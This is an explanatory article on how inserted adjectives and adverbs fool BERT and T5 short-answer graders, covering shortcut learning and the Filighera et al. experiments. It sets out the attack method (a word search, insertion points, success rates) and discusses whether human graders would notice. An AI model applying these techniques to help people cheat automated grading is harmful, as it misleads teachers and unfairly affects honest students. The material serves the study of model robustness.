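# Why inserted adjectives and adverbs can fool neural text classifiers: lexical cues and shortcut learning in grading models

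## How a neural model grades a short answer, and what a shortcut is

In automatic short answer grading, a computer scores free-text answers, from a phrase to a few paragraphs long, for their content rather than their style or grammar. Early systems relied on hand-written rules and keyword matching. Later ones use neural language models trained on answers that people have graded, and on some datasets these come close to human graders. However, adding an adjective or adverb to a wrong answer can make these models grade it as correct.

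*Cheating Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Filighera, Ochs and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a question about why the root grows first when a seed germinates. The grading model compares each student's answer with a reference answer, which here says that the root can then take up water for the plant. One pupil wrote, "The root grew because it needs to help the plant stand up." The model rightly labelled this incorrect, but with "immediately" inserted before "needs", it labelled the answer correct. The new version still doesn't mention water, and a teacher would have no more reason to accept it.

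### The grading task

The pupil's answer comes from SciEntsBank, a public collection of school science answers. Pupils in grades 3 to 6 across North America wrote these answers for a standardised science assessment, explaining their beliefs, typically in one or two sentences (Dzikovska, Nielsen and Brew, 2012, *Towards Effective Tutorial Feedback for Explanation Questions*). The following year, a research competition turned about 10,000 of the answers, to 197 questions, into a benchmark (Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013, *SemEval-2013 Task 7*). Each item has a question, a reference answer and a student answer, and the grader has to return a label.

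The version that matters here has three labels. "Correct" means that the student answer is a complete and correct paraphrase of the reference answer. "Contradictory" means that it explicitly contradicts the reference answer. "Incorrect" covers everything else, including half-right answers, irrelevant answers and "I don't know". The training data contain 2,008 correct answers, 2,462 incorrect and 499 contradictory.

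To assign these labels, annotators compared each pupil's answer with a reference answer broken into facets, each consisting of roughly two key terms and the relation between them. For each facet, they marked whether the pupil had understood it, contradicted it, mentioned something related or left it out. Fixed rules then converted these marks into a label. An answer that contradicts even one facet is contradictory, and only an answer that covers all the expected facets is correct. "Immediately" does not express any facet about water, so under these rules adding it cannot make the answer about the root correct.

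Grading in this form closely resembles an established task called recognising textual entailment, or natural language inference, which means deciding whether one text follows from another. By the usual definition, a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Dzikovska and colleagues treated the question and the student answer together as the text, and the reference answer as the hypothesis. The text has to include the question because pupils leave out what it already mentions. For example, when asked how to tell which of two minerals is harder, one pupil wrote only that the harder "will leave a scratch on the other". In a sample the organisers checked, none of the answers with a label other than "correct" entailed the reference answer, as expected. Some of the correct answers didn't entail it either, because teachers had given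 credit for understanding that the pupil never spelled out.

Paraphrase detection is also closely related to short answer grading. The task is to decide whether two texts mean the same thing, which is a stricter relation than one following from the other. *The Influence of Variance in Learner Answers on Automatic Content Scoring* (2019), an overview of the field from the University of Duisburg-Essen, groups short answer grading with these tasks because in all of them a program judges how the meanings of two texts relate. Essay scoring differs because it usually also counts style, grammar and spelling. Grading, entailment and paraphrase detection are similar enough that Filighera and colleagues could run the same attack on data from all three.

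A program can also grade by word overlap. As a baseline, Dzikovska, Nielsen and Brew built a decision tree on eight measures of how many words a student answer shares with the reference answer and with the question. Inserting "immediately" into an answer to the seed question cannot raise any of these measures, because the word appears in neither the reference answer nor the question. A neural classifier, by contrast, takes the full wording of the answer as input, so any word in it can affect the label.

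### From text to label

One of the two models in the insertion experiment was BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). Its developers pretrained it by hiding 15% of the word pieces in a large body of books and Wikipedia text and training the network to restore them from the words on either side. To make a grader, researchers then fine-tune BERT, which means training it further on labelled examples, here student answers labelled by people. The fine-tuned classifier turns text into a label in a few steps.

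A tokeniser cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. It joins the reference answer and the student answer into one sequence, with a separator between them and a special classification marker in front. Some graders also include the question. The model then converts each token into a vector. In the smaller version of BERT, this vector has 768 numbers and is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position and one for the text it belongs to.

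At this point, "root" in first position would have the same vector in every answer. The vectors then pass through twelve layers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mix of the vectors of all the other tokens in both texts. The vector for "root" therefore comes to depend on its context, and adding one word can change the vectors of all the other tokens. The classification marker has no meaning of its own, but its vector collects information from the whole sequence in the same way. The output layer uses only this vector and multiplies it by one set of weights per label, which gives three scores.

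The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one. Writing z for a score,

p(correct) = exp(z_correct) / [exp(z_correct) + exp(z_incorrect) + exp(z_contradictory)],

and likewise for the other two labels. The classifier returns the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. With three labels, confidence can be as low as just over one third. It is also no guarantee, since a classifier can give 0.95 to a wrong label.

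A small change in score matters more when the leading scores are close. In both examples below, which use invented figures, an inserted word raises the score for "correct" by 0.3 and leaves the other two scores unchanged.

| Answer | Scores: incorrect, correct, contradictory | Probabilities, in the same order | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful, as written | 1.2, 1.0, −0.5 | 0.50, 0.41, 0.09 | incorrect |
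| Doubtful, word added | 1.2, 1.3, −0.5 | 0.44, 0.48, 0.08 | correct |
| Clear, as written | 4.0, 1.0, −0.5 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.01 | incorrect |
| Clear, word added | 4.0, 1.3, −0.5 | 0.93, 0.06, 0.01 | incorrect |

The adverb adds 0.3 points each time, which multiplies the odds of "correct" against "incorrect" by about 1.35. That is enough to change the label of the doubtful answer, which lies near the boundary between two labels, but the clear answer would need ten times as many points. Filighera and colleagues therefore expected their insertions to work mainly on answers that the model had graded with low confidence. The table is simplified in that it gives the adverb a fixed value. The vectors depend on context, so an adverb that adds 0.3 points to one answer may add nothing to the next, or a great deal.

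### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

Fine-tuning adjusts all of the network's weights, about 110 million in the smaller BERT, to raise the probability of the label that people gave. No step forces the network to compare the two answers, so it can learn to use any feature of the input that helps predict that label, including features that have nothing to do with the science.

A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and a label that holds in the data but is not what makes the label right. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) write the statistical part of this as P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), meaning that label y is more or less common among examples with attribute a than in the whole dataset. About 40% of the SciEntsBank training answers are correct, so the condition would hold for an adverb that appeared in ten of them if seven of those ten were correct. It would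 presumably also hold for the word "water" in answers to the seed question, where the association is legitimate. Deciding which associations are spurious therefore requires a judgement about the task, in this case that an answer is right because of what it states about roots and water, whether or not it contains an adverb of haste.

A correlation in the data also doesn't prove that a trained model uses it. In MNLI, a large inference dataset, the odds that a pair of sentences is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. To test whether BERT relies on such features, Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model edit the feature out of an example while preserving the relation between the two sentences, then measure whether the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. Of ten features that correlated with a label in MNLI, BERT depended on nine, and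 RoBERTa, a close relative trained on the same labelled data, depended on six.

A model that bases its decisions on such a correlation has learned a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They bring together failures from image recognition, language processing and other fields, which researchers had mostly treated as separate problems. In their toy example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but it did no better than guessing once the stars and moons could appear in any of these places, because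 it had learned their location and ignored their shape.

At least three rules fit the original pictures: one based on shape, one on location, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three correctly label every training picture and every test picture from the same source, so scores on those test pictures can't show which rule the network uses. Geirhos and colleagues therefore sort decision rules by the range of data on which they work. Some fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples of the same kind, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts work on both and fail only when the data change in a way that separates the cue from the label. The intended rule still works after such a change.

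Most machine learning benchmarks are built like the first star-and-moon test. Their builders shuffle the examples and set a random part aside for testing. SciEntsBank, for example, has a test set called "unseen answers", made up of randomly chosen answers to the same questions that appear in training. If an adverb tends to accompany correct answers in the training set, it will probably do so in the test set too. When the content leaves a grader in doubt, a word that accompanies correct answers seven times out of ten helps more often than it hurts, so a model that uses it can score higher than one that does not.

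The competition organisers also held back some whole questions, and all of three of the fifteen science modules, to test how well graders handle new material. Those test sets can expose a rule tied to one question, such as looking for a keyword from its reference answer, but they are a weaker check for rules based on habits of wording. Pupils of the same ages wrote all the answers, so if those who know more science also use more adverbs, the correlation will appear in every test set.

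### Adversarial examples and two opposite errors

One way to deliberately break a correlation is to add the cue and change nothing else. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that the model mislabels it, while its true label stays the same. To keep the true label the same, Filighera and colleagues removed "not" and similar words from their list of insertions, because a negation can turn an answer that contradicts the reference into one that agrees with it, and the model would then be right to change its label. Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial examples as at least partly a result of shortcut learning, and a successful attack as a sign that something like it may be happening. A successful attack doesn't prove this, since an answer near the decision boundary can also change label for reasons that no one can trace to a pattern in the training data.

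In the seed-root case, the model reacts to a change that should not matter. A model can also ignore a change that should matter. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call the first kind of error fickle and the second obstinate. If f(x) is the model's label for a text x and O(x) is the true label, then a changed text x′ is a fickle adversarial example when f(x′) ≠ f(x) but O(x′) = O(x), and an obstinate one when f(x′) = f(x) but O(x′) ≠ O(x). An obstinate grader would still accept the reference answer about roots after someone replaced "can" with "cannot". One shortcut can cause both errors. A network that sorts stars and moons by location makes a fickle error when a star is moved to a moon's corner and it labels the star a moon. It makes an obstinate error when a moon replaces a star in the same place and it still outputs "star".

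Their examples come from BERT models trained on sentence pairs. One pair has the premise that employers are still driving and the hypothesis that employers "have continued to operate motor vehicles". BERT labelled it entailment with 99.3% confidence. Replacing "employers" with "employer" in the premise and "continued" with "incessant" in the hypothesis changed the label to neutral, at 94.7%. When "employers" was replaced with "employee" in the hypothesis, the hypothesis no longer followed from the premise, but BERT still labelled the pair entailment, at 99.5%. The two synonym substitutions produce bad English, so it is debatable whether they preserve the meaning. But they show that changing two words can move a text from one confident label to another, and that such errors can happen far from the decision boundary.

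On the MNLI test pairs, synonym substitution fooled an ordinarily trained BERT in about 37% of attempts, and replacing one word with its antonym fooled it in about 57%. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the synonym attack could change any number of words. The antonym rate is also probably somewhat too high, because an antonym does not always change the true label, as Chen and colleagues concede.

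Defending a model against one kind of error can make it more prone to the other. Training BERT on randomly chosen synonym substitutions reduced the synonym attack's success rate to about 11% but raised the antonym attack's to 63%. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, had already found the same conflict in image classifiers, where defences against the first kind of error made the second kind worse. A grader trained to ignore stray adverbs might likewise learn to ignore "never".

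## Adjectives and adverbs inserted into wrong science answers

The adverb in the seed-root answer came from an automatic search. Filighera and colleagues released the experiment as a preprint in January 2022 and published it in a journal the following year. They wanted to know whether students could use such words to cheat a neural grader in an exam, so they designed the search around what a student would plausibly know.

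### What a student could know

Most existing attacks on text classifiers would be of little use to a student in an exam. Many need the model's gradients, which show how its output would respond to small changes in the input, or at least the probability it gives each label, and a student sees neither. Most attacks also change one specific text until its label flips, so the student would have to know beforehand exactly what they were going to write, or run the attack during the exam.

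Filighera and colleagues assumed only that students could see how the grader had marked earlier answers. Students could do so if the same model marked their homework all semester, or if they could practise on it as often as they liked. Without any technical skill, they could then find words that make the grader more likely to mark an answer correct, memorise a few and add them to their exam answers.

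Adjectives and adverbs suit this plan because they are inconspicuous and rarely make a wrong answer right, at least in subjects where facts matter more than style. The group had earlier found short nonsense phrases that could fool a grading model when added to any answer, but a teacher who saw the same phrase repeatedly would suspect cheating. A student who uses too many adjectives can say that is their writing style.

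### How the search worked

The candidate words came from the Brown Corpus, a collection of English news articles, reviews, fiction and other texts in which every word is tagged with its part of speech. The researchers went through all pairs of neighbouring words and kept adjectives directly before a noun, proper noun or pronoun, and adverbs directly before a verb. The phrase "the blue door" would put "blue" on the list, but the sentence "the door is blue" would not.

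They then removed the words on a standard stop-word list, which contains mostly very common function words and includes "not". They took the 100 most frequent adjectives and adverbs from the remaining words. Rarer words might have fooled the models more often, but a teacher would notice a word like "contumacious" in a ten-year-old's answer.

An adjective could go before any noun or pronoun in a pupil's answer, and an adverb before any verb. The seed-root answer has seven such places, three for adjectives (before "root", "it" and "plant") and four for adverbs (before "grew", "needs", "help" and "stand"). The program tried the words in all of these places, producing several hundred versions of the answer, and had the grader label each one. *Automatic Short Answer Grading Using Neural Models* (Filighera, 2023), a doctoral thesis that describes the experiment in more detail, specifies that no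 version contained more than one added word.

The search started only from incorrect answers that the grader had correctly labelled incorrect. Answers it had already mislabelled needed no attack, and including them would have made the attack look stronger than it was.

Alongside BERT, the researchers tested T5, a somewhat newer Google model that generates its label as text instead of computing a score for each label. They fine-tuned the smaller "base" version of each model separately on four datasets: SciEntsBank, MNLI, Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE, just under 6,000 pairs of texts), and the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC, 5,800 pairs of sentences). With the attack, they tried to make the models wrongly predict an entailment in the inference datasets and a paraphrase in MRPC.

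For comparison, they attacked the same BERT models with TextFooler, a method that Jin and colleagues published in 2020. TextFooler deletes words to find out which affect the model's probabilities most, then replaces those words with synonyms. T5 doesn't readily provide the probabilities that TextFooler needs, so the comparison covers only BERT.

### How far accuracy fell

The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after each attack, with the loss in percentage points in brackets. Because of rounding, some losses differ by 0.1 from the difference between the two accuracies shown. "Matched" MNLI pairs come from the same genres of text as the training data, and "mismatched" pairs come from other genres.

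| Test set | BERT before | BERT, word inserted | BERT, TextFooler | T5 before | T5, word inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciEntsBank, unseen answers | 83.5 | 73.1 (−10.4) | 75.1 (−8.4) | 82.7 | 66.3 (−16.4) |
| SciEntsBank, unseen questions | 65.5 | 48.9 (−16.6) | 52.7 (−12.8) | 75.5 | 54.6 (−20.9) |
| SciEntsBank, unseen domains | 76.0 | 60.7 (−15.3) | 61.2 (−14.9) | 72.4 | 55.4 (−17.0) |
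| MNLI, matched | 83.2 | 73.1 (−10.1) | 64.9 (−18.2) | 76.6 | 66.6 (−10.0) |
| MNLI, mismatched | 81.6 | 71.0 (−10.6) | 63.6 (−17.9) | 77.3 | 66.9 (−10.5) |
| RTE | 60.3 | 48.1 (−12.2) | 44.3 (−16.0) | 66.4 | 54.2 (−12.2) |
| MRPC | 69.4 | 59.0 (−10.4) | 56.1 (−13.3) | 73.4 | 51.6 (−21.8) |

Inserting a single word thus made the models lose between 10 and 22 points. The journal article gives this range in its abstract but "8 to 22" in its main text. Filighera puts BERT's losses at 8.4 to 18.2 points, but these are the smallest and largest losses caused by TextFooler. The insertions caused BERT to lose 10.1 to 16.6 points.

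On the three SciEntsBank test sets, the insertions did slightly more damage to BERT than TextFooler did, by 0.4 to 3.8 points. TextFooler did more damage on the other datasets, by 2.9 to 8.1 points. The insertion method had no access to the model's probabilities, but it made up for this by trying far more versions of each text. On the unseen answers, it found 1,137 successful versions, while TextFooler found 87.

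### What the accuracy figures measure

These accuracy percentages probably cover only part of each test set. Filighera and colleagues report that, on the unseen answers, inserted words fooled BERT on 26 answers and lowered its accuracy by 10.4 points, so the accuracy must be calculated over about 26 / 0.104 = 250 answers. The T5 figures also give 41 / 0.164 = 250. The full unseen-answers set contains 540 answers, of which 249 are labeled "incorrect", according to Dzikovska and colleagues.

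The same division works for the other test sets:

| Test set | Affected items ÷ loss in accuracy | Items labelled "incorrect", or the equivalent | All labelled items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciEntsBank, unseen answers | about 250 | 249 | 540 |
| SciEntsBank, unseen questions | about 368 | 368 | 733 |
| SciEntsBank, unseen domains | about 2,230 | 2,228 | 4,562 |
| MNLI, matched | about 3,110 | 3,123 | 9,815 |
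| MRPC | about 578 | 578 | 1,725 |

The MNLI counts come from *The COVMis-Stance dataset* (2022), a study of pandemic misinformation on Twitter that used MNLI as extra training data. Only the neutral pairs fit, which makes sense if the researchers treated "neutral" as the counterpart of "incorrect" and left out the contradictions. The Association for Computational Linguistics page *Paraphrase Identification (State of the art)* lists 1,725 test pairs for MRPC, of which 1,147 are paraphrases, leaving 578 that are not. RTE gives about 131 items, a little under half of the 277 development pairs that PyTorch lists, as one would expect if the rest were entailments.

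"Accuracy" here seems to mean the share of truly incorrect answers that the model labels incorrect. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but the sizes match so closely that coincidence is unlikely. It also fits the group's thesis, which reports accuracy on incorrect answers alone for the earlier trigger phrases.

The losses would be much smaller if they were measured over whole test sets, with the correct and contradictory answers left unchanged. BERT's 26 lost answers are 4.8% of the 540 unseen answers, and T5's 41 are 7.6%. The largest loss on SciEntsBank, T5's on unseen questions, would shrink from 20.9 points to 10.5.

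It also weakens the paper's conclusion that at least some of T5's better performance came from unreliable statistical features. Filighera and colleagues infer this because T5 scored higher than BERT on unseen questions and on MRPC before the attack, but then lost more points. If the figures cover only wrong answers, however, a model that labelled every answer incorrect would score 100. T5's score of 75.5 against BERT's 65.5 would then show only that T5 rejected more wrong answers, and it may have rejected more right ones too.

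To judge the risk of cheating, it is more useful to look at the share of correctly rejected answers that an inserted word could get accepted. BERT correctly rejected about 208 of the 249 incorrect unseen answers, and an inserted word could get 26 of those (12.5%) accepted. T5 correctly rejected about 206, and the same method worked on 41 of those (20%). On questions not seen in training, BERT's share doubled to about 25% and T5's rose to about 28%. On unseen domains, the shares were about 20% for BERT and 23% for T5.

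BERT graded answers to those new questions poorly even before the attack. It mislabelled about 127 of the 368 incorrect answers, and the insertions added another 61 errors. In total, it mislabelled more than half of the answers, but most of those errors were there before the attack. Some of the original errors would not have earned a pupil credit, because BERT labelled those answers contradictory instead of incorrect.

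### One success among hundreds of attempts

These shares describe the best an attacker could do with one word, because an answer counted as lost if even one of its several hundred versions succeeded. Most versions failed. BERT's 1,137 successful versions came from 26 answers, about 44 each. If the other answers offered roughly as many places for a word as the seed-root answer does, only around 1 or 2% of the versions the program tried on BERT's 208 rejected answers succeeded. This is a rough estimate of how often a pupil would succeed by inserting a random word in a random place.

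A pupil with a list of proven words should do better than that, but the experiment didn't measure how much better, which is what matters for the exam scenario. The search identified which words fooled the models most often, but Filighera and colleagues report no trial in which they chose a handful of those words in advance, inserted them into new answers and counted the extra marks. They had tested their trigger phrases in roughly this way, by adding one fixed phrase to every incorrect answer.

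The search also differs from an exam because the program tried its insertions on answers already known to be wrong and could check which version worked. A pupil hands in one version, often without knowing whether the answer is right. An inserted word might have no effect, or it might make the grader reject an answer that it would otherwise have accepted. The experiment didn't insert words into correct answers, so it didn't measure how often that would happen.

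There is some reason to expect attacks to succeed much less often when the attacker has to choose a general rule in advance. Ribeiro and colleagues, whose 2018 method Filighera and colleagues describe as similar to their own, looked for replacement rules that would work on any text, such as doubling a question mark. Their rules changed only 1 to 4% of predictions. Their task was harder, though, because every replacement had to preserve the meaning of the text, whereas an inserted adjective only has to leave the answer wrong.

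The assumption about practice is also generous. Trying several hundred versions of each of 208 answers takes tens of thousands of verdicts, far more than a pupil could collect by hand from a semester's homework. A pupil would need a script and a grader that sets no limit on submissions, or friends to share the work. But a pupil could find a few useful words without repeating the whole search, and then share them with the entire class.

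Filighera also let 24 students in a university course on educational technology try to fool a grader by hand. They could submit as many answers as they liked to a BERT model trained on SciEntsBank, and they saw only the label it assigned. Of the 328 answers that the students marked as incorrect, the model labelled 44 as correct, or 13.4%. This is only slightly higher than its ordinary error rate of 12.4% on the incorrect unseen answers in SciEntsBank.

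The two rates come from different questions, and the students had little reason to keep trying after finding the five interesting examples their coursework required. Filighera expects that students trying to raise their grades would do better. Several students in the study noticed weaknesses, such as the model's sensitivity to keywords. Still, the study doesn't show that people who see only a grader's verdicts can quickly learn to fool it.

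An attacker could also do better than the program, which added only one word per answer, chose it from a short list of common words and inserted it only directly before a noun, pronoun or verb. Filighera thinks that adding several words would raise the success rate considerably. The results are therefore an upper limit for adding one word from this list, but not for attacks of this kind in general.

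### Whether the answers stayed wrong

All of this assumes that the inserted word left the answer incorrect. The stop list was supposed to keep out negations, but it missed "never" and the near-negations "barely", "hardly" and "rarely". Filighera lists all four among the ten adverbs that caused the most errors on the unseen answers.

The search appears to have left out contradictory answers, which a negation could most easily correct, so the problem is less serious than it might seem. An answer that is wrong because it doesn't mention water is still wrong after "never" is inserted. But accepting an answer because of "never" is a different mistake from accepting it because of "immediately". "Never" changes what the pupil is claiming, so the mistake may have as much to do with how the grader handles negation as with stray adverbs.

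Some of the adjectives are also risky because they can make a wrong answer correct. The ten most successful ones include "higher", "high", "low" and "small", and school science answers often depend on such words. Suppose the reference answer says that a tighter string makes a higher pitch, and a pupil has written only that it makes "a pitch". Inserting "higher" would complete the answer, and the grader would be right to accept it. How often this happened isn't known.

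Many of the answers were also partly right before the insertions. Dzikovska and colleagues counted 113 such answers among the 249 incorrect unseen answers and 175 among the 368 incorrect answers to unseen questions. Accepting a partly right answer is still a mistake under the marking rules, but a smaller one than accepting an answer that misses the point entirely. The results don't show how many of the affected answers were partly right.

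Filighera and colleagues therefore asked seven experienced graders to judge 30 answers, each to a different question, in which an inserted word had fooled T5. The graders routinely marked short answers for university courses, mainly in computer science. When choosing the sample, the researchers favoured short answers and avoided questions that relied on a picture or table.

Four of the graders saw the pupils' original answers, and the other three saw the same answers with the added word. All seven had the questions and reference answers, and they knew that some answers might have been manipulated to fool an automatic grader. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how correct it was, how natural it sounded as human writing, and how strongly they suspected the pupil of trying to cheat.

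| Scale | Mean, original answers | Mean, word inserted | Agreement, original | Agreement, word inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3.01 | 2.81 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Naturalness | 3.68 | 3.09 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Suspicion | 1.85 | 1.99 | 0.13 | −0.11 |

The researchers averaged each answer's ratings and compared the 30 averages from one group with the 30 from the other using Mann–Whitney tests, which work on ranks. They could rule out an increase in correctness of half a point or more (p = 0.015). The added words did not make the answers better on the whole, which is the main requirement for the attack. However, a test on averages can't rule out that one or two of the 30 answers became correct.

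The graders also gave the original, supposedly wrong answers a 4 or 5 for correctness in 40% of their ratings, which fits with the many partly right answers in the dataset.

Another study from the same group adds support, though it used other kinds of edit. Filighera, Tschesche and colleagues (2022) wanted to show learners how to improve a wrong answer, so they used programs to search for small changes that would make a grading model accept it. They found such changes for roughly a quarter of the incorrect answers in each of three datasets, including SciEntsBank. When experts checked the edited answers, nearly all were still wrong.

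### Whether people noticed

The graders found the altered answers less natural (p = 0.004), a medium-sized effect (r = 0.34). This may be partly because the program inserted words wherever the grammar allowed, including places where a pupil presumably would not put them. For example, one altered answer explained why sand and flour separate in water with "Because one is heavy and high one is not."

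The result for suspicion is harder to interpret. The researchers again tested for an increase of half a point or more and could rule it out (p = 0.031). They describe this as graders suspecting cheating "less or as often" when the answers contained an added word, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. Average suspicion rose slightly, from 1.85 to 1.99, and a true increase of 0.3 points, for example, would be compatible with the result. Filighera and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect minor effects reliably and that the suspicion result in particular needs a larger study.

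Another weakness is that each group had only three or four graders, and no one rated both kinds of answer. One unusually strict or trusting grader could therefore shift a whole group's average, and the tests can't separate such a shift from the effect of the inserted words. The graders' standards did differ, as the low agreement in the table shows. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.67, and all the scales fell well below that.

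In the group with the original answers, one grader ranked them for naturalness in an order almost unrelated to anyone else's. The other three agreed reasonably well, with an average rank correlation of 0.57. Within both groups, the graders hardly agreed on how suspicious the answers were. The researchers had deliberately not explained what cheating an automatic grader might look like, and they conclude that each grader came up with their own theory.

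Those theories all linked suspicion to weak answers. Among the original, unaltered answers, graders were more suspicious when an answer sounded less natural (a correlation of −0.41) and when it was less correct (−0.51). Whenever graders gave a 4 or 5 for suspicion, the survey asked whether they would take action, such as talking to the pupil or telling a superior. They said yes for 14 of the 120 ratings of original answers, but for only 5 of the 90 ratings of altered ones. Two of the four graders would have acted on a pupil's genuine attempt to explain a test for calcite, which included the words "get the strange then is quiet it".

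One grader remarked that it was hard to tell bad English from unnatural English. All seven graders spoke English fluently, but none was a native speaker, and Filighera and colleagues suggest that American schoolteachers might be better at telling a clumsy sentence from a manipulated one. Until someone tests that, the study gives little reason to think that human graders would notice inserted words, and some reason to worry that they would suspect honest pupils of cheating. The researchers raise the same concern about low-performing students and those with poor language skills, and recommend teaching graders what real attacks look like.

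### Students who use fewer adjectives

Pupils who struggle with language might also lose marks unfairly. Filighera and colleagues give the example of students with developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty in learning and using language, who are likely to use fewer or simpler adjectives than their classmates. A grader trained on data like SciEntsBank, where adjectives tend to accompany good marks, could give their correct but plainly worded answers too low a mark.

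This harm doesn't depend on anyone cheating, so it could affect many more answers than the attack would. But the experiment offers only indirect evidence for it. Adding a word to a wrong answer can make a model accept it, but that doesn't mean the model will reject a right answer without such words, particularly if the attack works mainly on answers that already scored close to the pass mark. A direct test would remove adjectives and adverbs from correct answers, keep only the edited answers that are still correct, and count how many the grader marks as wrong.

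## Why particular words move the prediction

To find out why some words fooled the graders more often than others, Filighera and colleagues counted how often the most successful ones occur in the SciEntsBank training answers. They expected to find these words mostly in correct answers. Many fit this pattern, but others hardly occur in the training answers.

### The words in the training data

The table gives the counts for the ten adjectives that caused the most errors on the unseen answers.

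| Adjective | In the 2,008 correct answers | In the 2,462 incorrect answers | In the 499 contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| higher | 75 | 14 | 13 |
| complete | 28 | 3 | 2 |
| high | 46 | 11 | 7 |
| low | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| final | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| entire | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| considerable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| small | 27 | 16 | 5 |
| next | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| major | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six of the ten words occur more often in correct answers than in incorrect ones, although the training set has more incorrect answers. Of the other four, three never appear in the training set, and "final" appears once, in an incorrect answer.

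Part of this tilt applies to adjectives in general. Correct answers contain an average of 1.1 adjectives and incorrect ones 0.8, partly because correct answers are longer (13.4 words against 11.7). An adjective with no special link to the label would be about 1.4 times as common in correct answers as in incorrect ones. "Higher" is 6.6 times as common in correct answers and "complete" is 11.4 times as common, but "small" and "next" are only about twice as common.

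The counts pool all the questions, so they don't show which ones an association comes from. "Higher" presumably belongs in the right answer to some questions, such as those about the pitch of a sound, and a grader should take it into account there. It becomes a shortcut if the grader applies what it learned from those questions to answers about seeds or minerals.

"Low" fits the pattern less well than it seems to. It occurs three times as often in correct answers as in incorrect ones, but its rate is highest in contradictory answers, at 3.2 occurrences per 100 answers compared with 1.2 in correct ones. A grader that had learned only from these counts might well label an answer containing "low" as contradictory, and the pupil would receive no marks.

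A classifier can't learn to associate a word with a label from training answers that never contain the word. Filighera and colleagues suggest that such words can still change the prediction because they resemble words that do occur in the training answers. After pretraining, words that people use in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors. "Entire" means much the same as "complete", so a network fine-tuned to respond to "complete" will probably respond to "entire" in a similar way.

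This is plausible for "entire", but "considerable", "major" and "final" have no such obvious partner in the list. Filighera and colleagues don't report how close any of the vectors are. Every word has some neighbours, so without measured distances the explanation could fit almost any result. Testing it would mean comparing the distances for these words with those for words that failed.

Filighera and colleagues also found one clear exception. "Better" was among the most successful words, even though it occurs 4 times in correct answers and 15 times in incorrect ones. Based on these counts, it should have made the grader more likely to reject an answer.

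### How far one word could shift an answer

A short calculation turns the counts into an estimate of how much a word might matter. Leaving contradictory answers aside, "higher" occurs 75 times in 2,008 correct answers and 14 times in 2,462 incorrect ones. The logarithm of the ratio between these two rates is called the log-likelihood ratio:

ln[(75/2008) / (14/2462)] = ln 6.57 ≈ 1.88.

Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, treats each word as separate evidence and adds up these values. Inserting "higher" would multiply the odds of "correct" against "incorrect" by 6.57. If an answer starts with a 35% chance of being correct, its odds are 0.35/0.65, or 0.54. Multiplying by 6.57 gives 3.54, or a chance of about 78%, so the label changes. An answer that starts at 5% reaches only about 26% and is still labeled incorrect.

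The same calculation gives, for each word, the lowest starting chance from which it could tip an answer over 50%.

| Word | Times as common in correct answers | Log-likelihood ratio | Lowest starting chance that it could tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 11.4 | 2.44 | 8% |
| higher | 6.6 | 1.88 | 13% |
| high | 5.1 | 1.63 | 16% |
| low | 3.7 | 1.30 | 21% |
| next | 2.2 | 0.79 | 31% |
| small | 2.1 | 0.73 | 33% |

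BERT's response to a word depends on the context, so it does not add up fixed word weights like this. Naive Bayes also counts overlapping evidence twice. If "higher" and "pitch" usually occur together in correct answers, "higher" adds less evidence beyond "pitch" than the table implies.

BERT's confidence scores provide a rough check on the calculation. Filighera and colleagues found that before successful insertions, BERT's confidence in the label "incorrect" was mostly between 0.45 and 0.65, compared with 0.8 to 1 for most of the wrong answers it correctly rejected. After the insertion, BERT was about as confident in "correct" as it had been in "incorrect". The inserted words therefore worked mainly on answers BERT was unsure about, as the researchers had expected and as the calculation predicts.

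However, the words seem to have shifted BERT's predictions less than the counts for "higher" would suggest. Suppose an answer has probabilities of 0.55 for incorrect, 0.40 for correct and 0.05 for contradictory, which are invented figures within the range that Filighera and colleagues report. To swap the first two, a word has to change the log-odds by 2 × ln(0.55/0.40), or 0.64, which is about a third of 1.88. If "higher" regularly had its full effect, it would also flip answers that BERT had rejected with a confidence of around 0.85. There were many such answers, but most successes came from answers that BERT had rejected less confidently.

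The researchers' plot counts successful versions rather than the answers they came from. Among the unseen answers, all 1,137 successful versions came from 26 answers, so a few very doubtful answers with many places to insert a word could account for much of the pattern.

### When a correlation is a fault

A word that occurs 14 times may lean towards one label by chance. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a standard statistical test for deciding whether the lean is real:

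z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share we would expect if the word and the label were unrelated. Gardner and colleagues set p₀ to one half for two labels and one third for three. SciEntsBank is not balanced, so its actual share of correct answers is a better value for p₀.

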